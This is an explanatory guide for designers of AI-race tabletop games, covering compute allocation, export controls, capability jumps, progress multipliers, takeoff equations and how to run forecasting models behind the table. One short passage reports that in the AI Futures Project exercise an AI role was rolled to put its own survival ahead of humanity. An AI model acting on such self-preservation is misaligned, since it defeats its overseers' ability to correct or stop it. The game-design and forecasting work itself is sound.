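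### What to use the compute for

A company can use the same chips to train a new model, run experiments, do safety work or serve customers. If a game's rules reserve all compute for research, players never have to choose between developing the next model and earning income now.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other exploratory work rather than the final training of models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A company with 20 compute tokens might therefore start with ten serving customers, six or seven on experiments, and the rest on final training and safety. Experiments could earn dice for research rolls, and a successful result would then need training before the company could deploy it.

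The reward for serving customers needs testing. Suppose each token spent on customers earns the company an extra half token, which it keeps from the next turn on. A company that starts with 20 tokens and always splits them evenly puts a total of 113 into research over six turns. One that uses every token for research puts in 120. But a company that serves only customers for three turns and then does only research for three puts in over 200. Experienced players will find this plan, and every company will then put off research until halfway through the game.

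The designer can prevent that by limiting how many customers an old model attracts. A company whose income falls whenever a rival releases a better model has to keep doing research to keep earning. Investors can also demand a minimum income each turn, so that a company can't abandon its customers once it sees the game is about to end.

Safety work should draw on the same compute tokens as other research, so that players see each turn why companies in Intelligence Rising tended to put it off. Teams should write their allocations in secret, so that a company can promise a fifth of its compute to safety and then break that promise. This gives rivals and governments a reason to demand inspections.

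### Export controls

Export controls show why a game should separate buying chips from using them. Contrary Research's sample orders include emergency controls on all chips above a certain speed. Players write such orders in ordinary language, and an AI game master decides the outcome without dice. This lets a government try any policy it can describe, but players can't predict how much compute a rival will lose.

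The umpire can calculate the effect of a ban on sales by tracking stocks and flows of compute. Suppose a country has ten units of compute, makes one more each quarter and imports another 1.5. The ban stops the imports but leaves the country's existing compute in place. After one quarter, the country has 11 units instead of 12.5, or 12 per cent less. After two years, it has 18 instead of 30, or 40 per cent less. The ban will therefore look weaker in a six-month game than in a two-year game, and the facilitator should point this out in the debrief.

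Remote access works differently because a ban on renting takes effect in the same turn. If the country's companies have ten units at home and rent four abroad, the ban cuts the compute they can use from 14 units to ten. A US licence rule of November 2026 deals with remote access to chips, so a game set after that date needs to cover rentals as well as sales. The umpire's sheet should list where the chips are separately from who uses them, because Epoch AI's 10 per cent for China counts only the compute located there.

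A licence requirement also lets the American team decide each turn whether to approve a deal, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Refusals should cost American chip and cloud companies some income. A company that tries to rent through an intermediary can make an opposed roll against the government enforcing the rule. Controls can't reduce a country's computing capacity below what its own chip production supports, although Chinese production may not make up for much of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A team that is short of chips may also try copying a rival's models.

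### What the detail costs

Each resource that teams track separately takes up playing time. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario website, says its exercise takes four hours with 8 to 14 people, and Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes 30-minute rounds that each cover a few months. Rounds of Intelligence Rising last about half an hour too. A team that spends two minutes on each of five resources uses a third of the round before it negotiates with anybody. If the umpire then spends a minute checking each resource for six teams, that takes another 30 minutes. Contrary Research allows two minutes for submitting orders, which leaves no time for resource accounting.

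A spreadsheet can do most of the arithmetic, and one player in each company can act as its finance director. Last turn's allocation should carry over unless the team changes it. Language models are a less obvious choice for this work. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, though newer models did not.

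Designers can also save time by tracking a resource separately only if players can gain, lose or withhold it on its own. Most AI race games need both talent and compute, because rivals can poach a company's researchers and a blockade can stop its chips independently of each other. They also need money if companies can go bankrupt, and electricity if governments can speed up or block new data centres. In a two-hour teaching game, each team needs only one number for talent, one for compute and one box for chips on the way. A ministry that wants to compare export controls needs the fuller accounts, and should plan for fewer turns or a longer day.

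## Sudden jumps and AI that speeds up AI research

Designers use "jump" for three different events. A team may make a rare discovery that puts it months ahead of the trend. Capability may rise steadily until it crosses a threshold and its effects on the world change abruptly. Or AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. These events need different rules because a discovery happens once, crossing a threshold requires no unusual progress, and a feedback loop continues until something stops it.

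### Rare discoveries

A rule for discoveries needs a chance per turn and a size. A separate roll for rare events can determine whether a discovery happens, and an open-ended die can determine how large it is. It is convenient to measure the size in months of ordinary progress. If a team normally takes 12 months to gain a level, a seven-month discovery moves it a little over halfway to the next one.

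A large jump could realistically put a model seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

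The jump was also narrow. The index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. By May, the number of serious flaws on record across 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An umpire can represent a narrow jump by awarding a discovery in a single field instead of moving the team along every track.

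The frequency of jumps is much harder to estimate. From January 2025 to June 2026, or six three-month turns, Epoch AI's index shows one jump of about seven months. That suggests a chance of one in six per turn, but a single event is compatible with any chance from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The count also depends on the definition of a jump. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump too, and including it and GPT-5.5 would triple the rate. Designers can therefore choose the frequency that suits the game, provided they don't present it as a measurement.

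Observers underestimated this jump at first. Some had tested an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. An umpire can reproduce this by telling rivals that a new system scores about as well as theirs, then revealing its real lead a turn later.

### Thresholds

Steady progress can have sudden effects when a task has many steps. If an AI system has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step cyberattack, it completes the whole attack 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a similar pattern, with continued improvement on separate hacking challenges but significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations.

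*Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos does not break the trend once we allow for its greater size and the time elapsed, but that it crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities became frightening. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, since Anthropic may have got ahead of the trend by building a larger model.

Mathematics may have had a threshold too. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI began to get groundbreaking mathematical results from a model at about 0.76. The company expects more transformative capabilities at around 0.70 to 0.68. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI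 theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

An umpire can handle thresholds by listing the effects before play, such as "AI can run a cyberattack from start to finish", and secretly drawing the level at which each one appears. Suppose a team gains three points of capability per turn, and an effect appears at four points plus the total of two dice. The effect will arrive between the second and sixth turns, with a 44 per cent chance that it arrives in the fourth. Players know which effects are coming but not when. The team's ordinary progress triggers each effect, so the umpire doesn't need to roll for success.

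### The progress multiplier

The simplest rule for a feedback loop is a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. In a three-month turn, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a team 4.5 months of ordinary progress, a multiplier of 3 gives nine months, and a multiplier of 10 gives 30 months. If each level takes 12 months of ordinary progress, a team with a multiplier of 10 gains two and a half levels in one turn, so a limit of one level per turn wouldn't work.

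The designer must define ordinary progress carefully, because recent trends already include the help that researchers get from AI. If that help has made research 1.5 times faster, a team with a multiplier of 3 over research without AI is moving only twice as fast as the recent trend.

A multiplier can also replace a long series of discoveries. IFP, an American policy think tank, considers a future in which jumps like Mythos happen every week or even every day. One seven-month jump a week would add 91 months of progress in a three-month turn, about as much as a multiplier of 30. The umpire should use the multiplier to save the time of making 13 rolls.

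Most published estimates instead measure how much more productive AI makes individual researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers and about four times in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. People often misjudge their own productivity, so these figures are weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individuals more than twice as productive (summarised in METR's *Notes*).

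### Whether compute holds research back

More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments. Designers can use any of the three rules for combining talent and compute in resource accounts. These rules give very different multipliers when AI raises researchers' productivity and compute stays the same. The table assumes that the team starts with equal amounts of talent and compute.

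| Gain in researchers' productivity | Average | Square root of the product | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 1 |

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to that scenario, describes the sceptics' objection that researchers need experiments to learn which new algorithms work, so extra intelligence can't help much without extra chips. AI 2027's forecasters replied that there are many small ways to get more from the same chips, such as having researchers who think faster. They had asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no more compute, and most said somewhat faster. The forecasters concluded that these gains would compound into superintelligence in about a year. But these researchers were imagining help that nobody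 had yet had, and "somewhat faster" fits both the first and second columns of the table.

Historical data have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour and compute replace each other by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. The table suggests why current evidence is of limited help. The first two rules give almost the same multiplier when AI doubles productivity, but differ by a factor of five when it raises productivity a hundredfold.

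For a game that opens in early 2027, a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 is a reasonable start. Taking the square root of gains of about two to four times gives this range, which is also close to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That estimate deserves caution because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

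### A growth equation

In a feedback loop, the multiplier itself rises as AI improves. An umpire can raise it by hand or use a short equation. Let A be the level of a team's software, meaning how much it can get from a fixed amount of compute. The growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^k

where c sets the starting pace. The exponent k is the gain from the extra research effort that better AI supplies, minus the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the two cancel out, k is zero and A doubles at regular intervals. Otherwise, each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before.

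At k = 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. At k = −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. The table shows how long a team takes if its first doubling lasts three months.

| Doublings | Growth in A | k = 0.2 | k = 0 | k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
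| 10 | about 1,000 times | 17 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 22 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| Endless | no limit | 23 months | never | never |

After one year, the three teams have completed 5.3, 4 and 3.4 doublings, so the choice of k has little effect on a game that covers a single year. By month 22, the first team has completed 20 doublings and the last has just passed five, so a designer needs to choose k carefully if the game runs into the second year.

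If k is positive, the rule soon produces infinite progress unless it has a ceiling. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, one researcher's median forecast for the first year of such an acceleration is a gain equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute. That is about 20 doublings, so 20 is a defensible limit for an extreme game.

A gentler method is to reduce k as software improves. If k starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.04 after each doubling, a team whose first doubling takes three months speeds up until a doubling takes two months, then slows down. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect spurts because AI will probably help with some parts of research more than others. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, overall efficiency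 only doubles. Some improvements also have limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can never run more than twice as fast.

The umpire should also delay the effect of each improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. In a game, a system that a team completes this turn could start to speed up the team's research next turn. This is more realistic than an instant effect and gives other players a chance to respond.

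### The dispute over k

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop can sustain itself. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For those points to double research effort, each has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

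This makes k negative, though the paper gives no value for it. If quadrupling research effort doubles the pace of research, k is about −0.2. But the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to have been growing. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, a gain of about 7 per cent per point is enough, and k becomes slightly positive, at about 0.05. Each doubling would then be only 3 per cent shorter than the last, which players would hardly notice.

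*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines an objection to high estimates of efficiency growth. Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Laboratories have been increasing their compute, which makes such algorithms look better than they would if compute stayed constant. In Davidson's invented example, a laboratory's yearly efficiency gain falls from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times when it holds compute constant.

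Davidson considers the drag on an intelligence explosion small, but in the example it lowers the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research inputs by about a quarter. In Davidson's model, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if that ratio exceeds 1. A reduction of a quarter would bring an uncorrected ratio of 1.2 below 1 and reverse the forecast, but would leave a ratio of 2 well above 1. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

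Neither side can yet justify a single value for k. In a note on their paper for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call its estimates very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fade but conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. A designer can put k = 0.2 on one hidden card and k = −0.2 on another, and let experts the sponsor trusts set the odds. The value should cover software alone. If the game already lets a company turn better AI into income and income into chips, including that loop in k would count it twice.

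### A jump, a backlog or a new pace

The most dramatic recent evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An umpire who treated this ratio as a progress multiplier would give OpenAI 21 months of progress in every three-month turn.

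That would be far too much, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that produced much of the progress before 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The sevenfold figure therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI was improving its models mainly by other means. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output.

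A backlog of unused research may also explain a sudden jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once in a model it completed around March 2026. This account fits the timing and doesn't require a feedback loop, though gw doesn't present it as certain. A game can include backlogs by letting a team store research progress until it has enough compute for a large training run. If a team releases two years of stored progress over six months, on top of its normal progress, it appears to have a multiplier of five, but then returns to its normal pace. Rivals who see only the results can't tell whether they are watching a backlog or the start of an intelligence explosion.

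Other measures show smaller but more lasting changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about two times, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. Anthropic's faster pace may therefore come from adopting the same training method later, not from AI doing its research.

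This suggests a separate rule for new training methods, which double a team's pace once and permanently. A discovery and a change of pace can also arrive together. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast fitted the data quite well. At that pace, a team takes about 11 months to gain an extra seven months of progress. The jump would therefore matter more than the faster pace in a game that covers less than a year, and less in a longer game.

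When a sudden jump occurs, players should not know whether it is a one-time jump or the start of a new trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. An umpire can announce each result in the same terms and let players decide how to respond.

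### When one team runs away with the game

A feedback loop can make the other players' choices irrelevant. Suppose two teams follow the growth equation, each with a first doubling of three months, but one starts three months earlier. The leader's software is twice as good when the second team starts. By the leader's 21st month, it is 76 times as good as the second team's if k is 0.2, still twice as good if k is zero, and 1.5 times as good if k is −0.2. Game designers call the growing lead at k = 0.2 a snowball. It may be an accurate picture of an AI race, but it leaves most players with nothing useful to do.

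One remedy is to shorten the time each turn represents. With a multiplier of 10, a nine-day turn contains three months of ordinary progress, so players can respond to each advance as often as they did before. Laws and chip deliveries then take many turns, which is a realistic disadvantage for governments, who will need faster moves, such as cutting off a data centre's power or taking control of a company by emergency order.

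Using AI to speed up AI research should also take up some of the leader's compute. AI systems that do research run on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work grew 100-fold in six months. If a team has to assign compute tokens to its AI researchers, it has fewer for experiments, safety work and customers. Rivals and governments can then slow the feedback loop by denying the leader chips.

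Other players should have their best opportunities before the threshold. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if China expected America to reach superintelligence three months before it did, China's leaders might consider striking American data centres, or the two countries might make a deal. Neither is possible if nobody sees the breakthrough coming, so the umpire needs to give warnings. AI 2027's forecasters expect companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use the resources to make faster progress. A sudden stop in a company's product releases could therefore be a clue, as could staff leaks and unusual demand for electricity.

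If one team still gets far ahead, the umpire can stop tracking research and use the remaining turns to find out what that team does with its lead. The leading team has to decide whether to trust its AI system, whom to tell and what to demand, while the other teams decide whether to cooperate, resist or surrender. This works best if at least two turns remain.

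## Running a forecasting model behind the table

A forecasting model can account for many of the players' choices at once, such as how much compute a company has, what share of it goes to research, how well the company guards its systems and whether it has agreed to pause. The model returns the company's capability and research speed at the end of the turn, and the umpire translates those numbers into events.

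### One turn, with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 20 compute tokens and normally puts 12 of them into research. Its progress multiplier is 2, so it makes six months of ordinary progress in a three-month turn. The model counts each month of ordinary progress as one point. The company starts the turn at 20 points, and the umpire has secretly set 24 points as the level at which AI can run whole software projects alone. These numbers are illustrative.

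During the turn, the US government persuades the company to move half its research compute to customers and safety work. The model multiplies research speed by the square root of the share that remains. The square root of one half is 0.71, so the speed falls from 2 to 1.41, and the company gains 4.2 points instead of six. It crosses the threshold about five days before the end of the turn and finishes at 24.2. If it had also stopped all research for a month, it would have finished at 22.8, and the government would have had more time to prepare.

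The company's weak security gives China's players a 20 per cent chance of stealing the new system. The theft succeeds if the umpire rolls 20 or less on percentile dice, but the umpire rolls 64, so it fails. The model then updates the progress multiplier. If each point adds 0.1, the multiplier will be 2.4 next turn, instead of 2.6 without the agreement.

Players can't do much with "24.2", so the umpire has to translate it into events. The company's players learn that their system finished a two-month project over a weekend. The government hears a vaguer version from a contact inside the company, and China's players learn only that the company has stopped hiring programmers. The umpire, not the model, decides what each group learns, and that decision may affect the next turn more than a difference of a few tenths of a point in the model's output.

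### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed model an umpire could use to adjudicate AI progress, and anyone can change its settings on a website. Its main inputs are compute and human labour. It combines training compute and software improvements into effective compute, which determines what AI can do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. That stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Each doubling of capability comes faster than the last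 if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The group runs the model many times with different parameter values. In some runs, the step from superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more compute.

The results have changed a lot. The model behind AI 2027, released in April 2025, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. Its replacement that December gave 2032, mainly because it modelled AI's help with research differently. By April 2026 the dates were getting earlier again, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved the date for the superhuman researcher to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar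 work would arrive before 2028.

An August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a version with only three parameters, which an umpire could run on paper. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers write software with AI help. Subtracting one gives the extra speed. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027.

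Two other changes in August made the full model more useful for games. It now simulates the leading company's training runs, so better software has no effect until the company trains a model with it. This reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff and lets users test limits on compute. The authors also decided to assume in their forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A game needs that baseline because the players' decisions determine any slowdowns. If a forecast already allowed for government intervention, a treaty negotiated in the game would count twice.

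### Davidson's model and other alternatives

Tom Davidson's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts from an estimate of how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, based on comparisons with the human brain. In the model, capability rises continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. The model splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. The user sets the gap in effective compute between automating 20 per cent of the tasks and automating all of them.

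Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the main result, that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. With six-month turns, the share of the world's work that AI could do would grow over about six turns, so this model suits a game about jobs and politics better than a model that concentrates on AI laboratories would.

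Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating the model with the new data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same approach to training requirements and gives 2034 with its median parameters. Both results come from the project's December 2025 summary, so a designer should rerun the models with current data.

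Davidson has since worked on narrower models of AI improving its own software without extra compute. Lifland and colleagues report that the latest of these, a toy model, gives superintelligence in about a year if such a feedback loop can sustain itself. Specialists dispute whether it can, so the model is more useful for setting the pace of a fast-world card than for deciding how often players should draw it.

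METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is partly a response to the complexity of the AI Futures Model. Its model has eight parameters instead of 33. The median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032, and most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, without assuming that AI fully automates coding or develops superhuman research taste. The forecast predates METR's recent evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, but a facilitator could explain all eight parameters in a debrief, which would be impractical with 33.

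### What the critics dispute

The blogger titotal criticized the original AI 2027 model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model's authors agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical path, and that two of their forecasts, for a benchmark and for the length of tasks AI could complete, were hard to reconcile. They also dropped one of their arguments for expecting growth in task length to speed up. They paid titotal $500 but maintained that the criticisms did not overturn their main conclusion. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they wrote that some of the points had helped them develop the model's replacement.

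More recent critics question what the models measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of task length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI 2027's figures were more than 100 times either company's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so an umpire whose model forecasts "one-year tasks" should not announce on that basis that AI has replaced a department.

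This criticism applies less to the August version of the AI Futures Model because its authors now give most weight to coding uplift. They made the change partly because nobody knows what task length an automated coder would need. But their evidence on uplift comes largely from staff surveys, which they think probably overstate it.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how the AI Futures Model gets from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. The model treats the second as another milestone of AI research. People who expect a longer wait often think that progress in other fields will depend on collecting data there, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not address that concern. The model's developers had already called their method of converting research ability into general ability "very rough". A designer can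 allow for the objection by keeping separate scores for AI research and for everything else, and making players spend time and money outside the laboratory to raise the second.

### How the group paces its own exercise

According to Adler, AI abilities in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise accelerate at the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, while the players choose how to respond. Adler played the AI and rolled dice only to determine its values. The rolls produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

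The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last part of the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, governments will consider extreme moves. Nobody therefore has to adjudicate whether the superhuman coder gets built. Most of the more than 30 runs have ended with superintelligence.

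In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. It therefore arrives by the end of the third half-hour round if each round covers three months, or during the fifth if each covers two. This timetable is quick to run and easy to explain, but it began as one person's forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says it was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

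The group has since checked the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. A facilitator could correct for this without changing any capabilities by having each three-month round cover four months. But in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a facilitator who slowed the exercise in August would have had reason to reconsider after the November estimate.

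Games in which governments cooperate can use a second timetable. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this delay as a recommendation, so players should get the extra decade only if they negotiate and maintain a deal.

The group does not appear to have published the exercise's rules. It offers a form for people who want to run the exercise or have the group run it for them, and in 2026 a commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* was still asking to see the rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell how a facilitator changes the pace after a treaty or a loss of compute, such as the missile strikes on data centres in one session. In the same discussion, a player who had tried both this exercise and The Endgame wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative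 strategies, but said both seemed limited by how quickly the game master could make ad hoc decisions.

### A real decision put to the model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks and applied to pretraining, while other research continued. An umpire ruling on this move in a game might well push the company's next breakthrough back by six weeks.

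In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that when the AI Futures Project ran the decision through its model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. By that estimate, the umpire's six weeks would be at least 14 times too long. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay, but even a week would be far less than most players would expect.

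The company was also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. It exceeds 14 days because each slower improvement delays the ones that depend on it.

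These results are a good reason to use a model, since people are bad at judging feedback loops by intuition, but they are weaker evidence about the real world. Gould and Bostock's estimates agree fairly well with the AI Futures Project's, but both come from the same model, so any mistake in it affects both. Nobody will observe what would have happened without the delay, and an error of a few days would be too small to detect anyway. In a game with three-month turns, the adjudicator can reasonably rule that postponing one training run has no effect on the date of the breakthrough.

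### Live runs, lookup tables and hidden draws

An umpire who runs the model during the session can handle combinations of decisions that the designer did not foresee, provided each decision corresponds to an input. The operator must know the model well, and a mistyped number can change the ending. The designer should save a copy of the model, because the AI Futures Project revised its own several times in 2026, and sessions run on different versions aren't comparable. The umpire should draw values for any uncertain parameters once and keep them for the whole game, since redrawing them each turn could make AI research easy in March and almost impossible in June.

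Running the model beforehand and printing the results is safer. The AI Futures Project's published estimates are enough to start a lookup table. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which describes it as a rough estimate.

| Decision | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
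| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

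*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) models waiting periods that apply throughout the takeoff. The longer one assumes that companies adopt it in January 2027, when the cap also starts, and apply it to every small improvement. If players adopt one of these policies halfway through the game, the umpire can't simply copy the paper's figure for the delay. The paper recommends combining a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, whose benefits are more long-term. The umpire can't add the two rows together to estimate the combined delay, because it could be longer or shorter than the sum. The umpire would have to run the model again to find out which.

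With three levels of compute, three research shares, three waiting periods and a choice of whether to pause, a team has 54 possible settings each turn. Over six turns, that makes about 25 billion histories, too many to list in a table. The designer can avoid listing them all by summarising the past as a current capability level. With ten levels and 54 settings, the table has only 540 entries and fits in a spreadsheet.

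Sometimes a single rule can serve as the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives the rule that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If the time horizon normally doubles every 3.6 months, it then doubles every 7.2 months, so over a six-month turn it grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2. However, the derivation assumes that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through software alone, so using the rule would settle in advance the question that many AI games are about.

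For most facilitated games, secretly drawing one of a few prepared runs would work better than a live run or a large table. The designer runs the model many times beforehand, picks several complete runs and draws one for the session. Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60 per cent chance within three. Ten cards can represent this: three with a takeoff of under a year, three with one to three years and four with longer. Each card lists the capability for every turn and adjustments for the few policies players are most likely to adopt.

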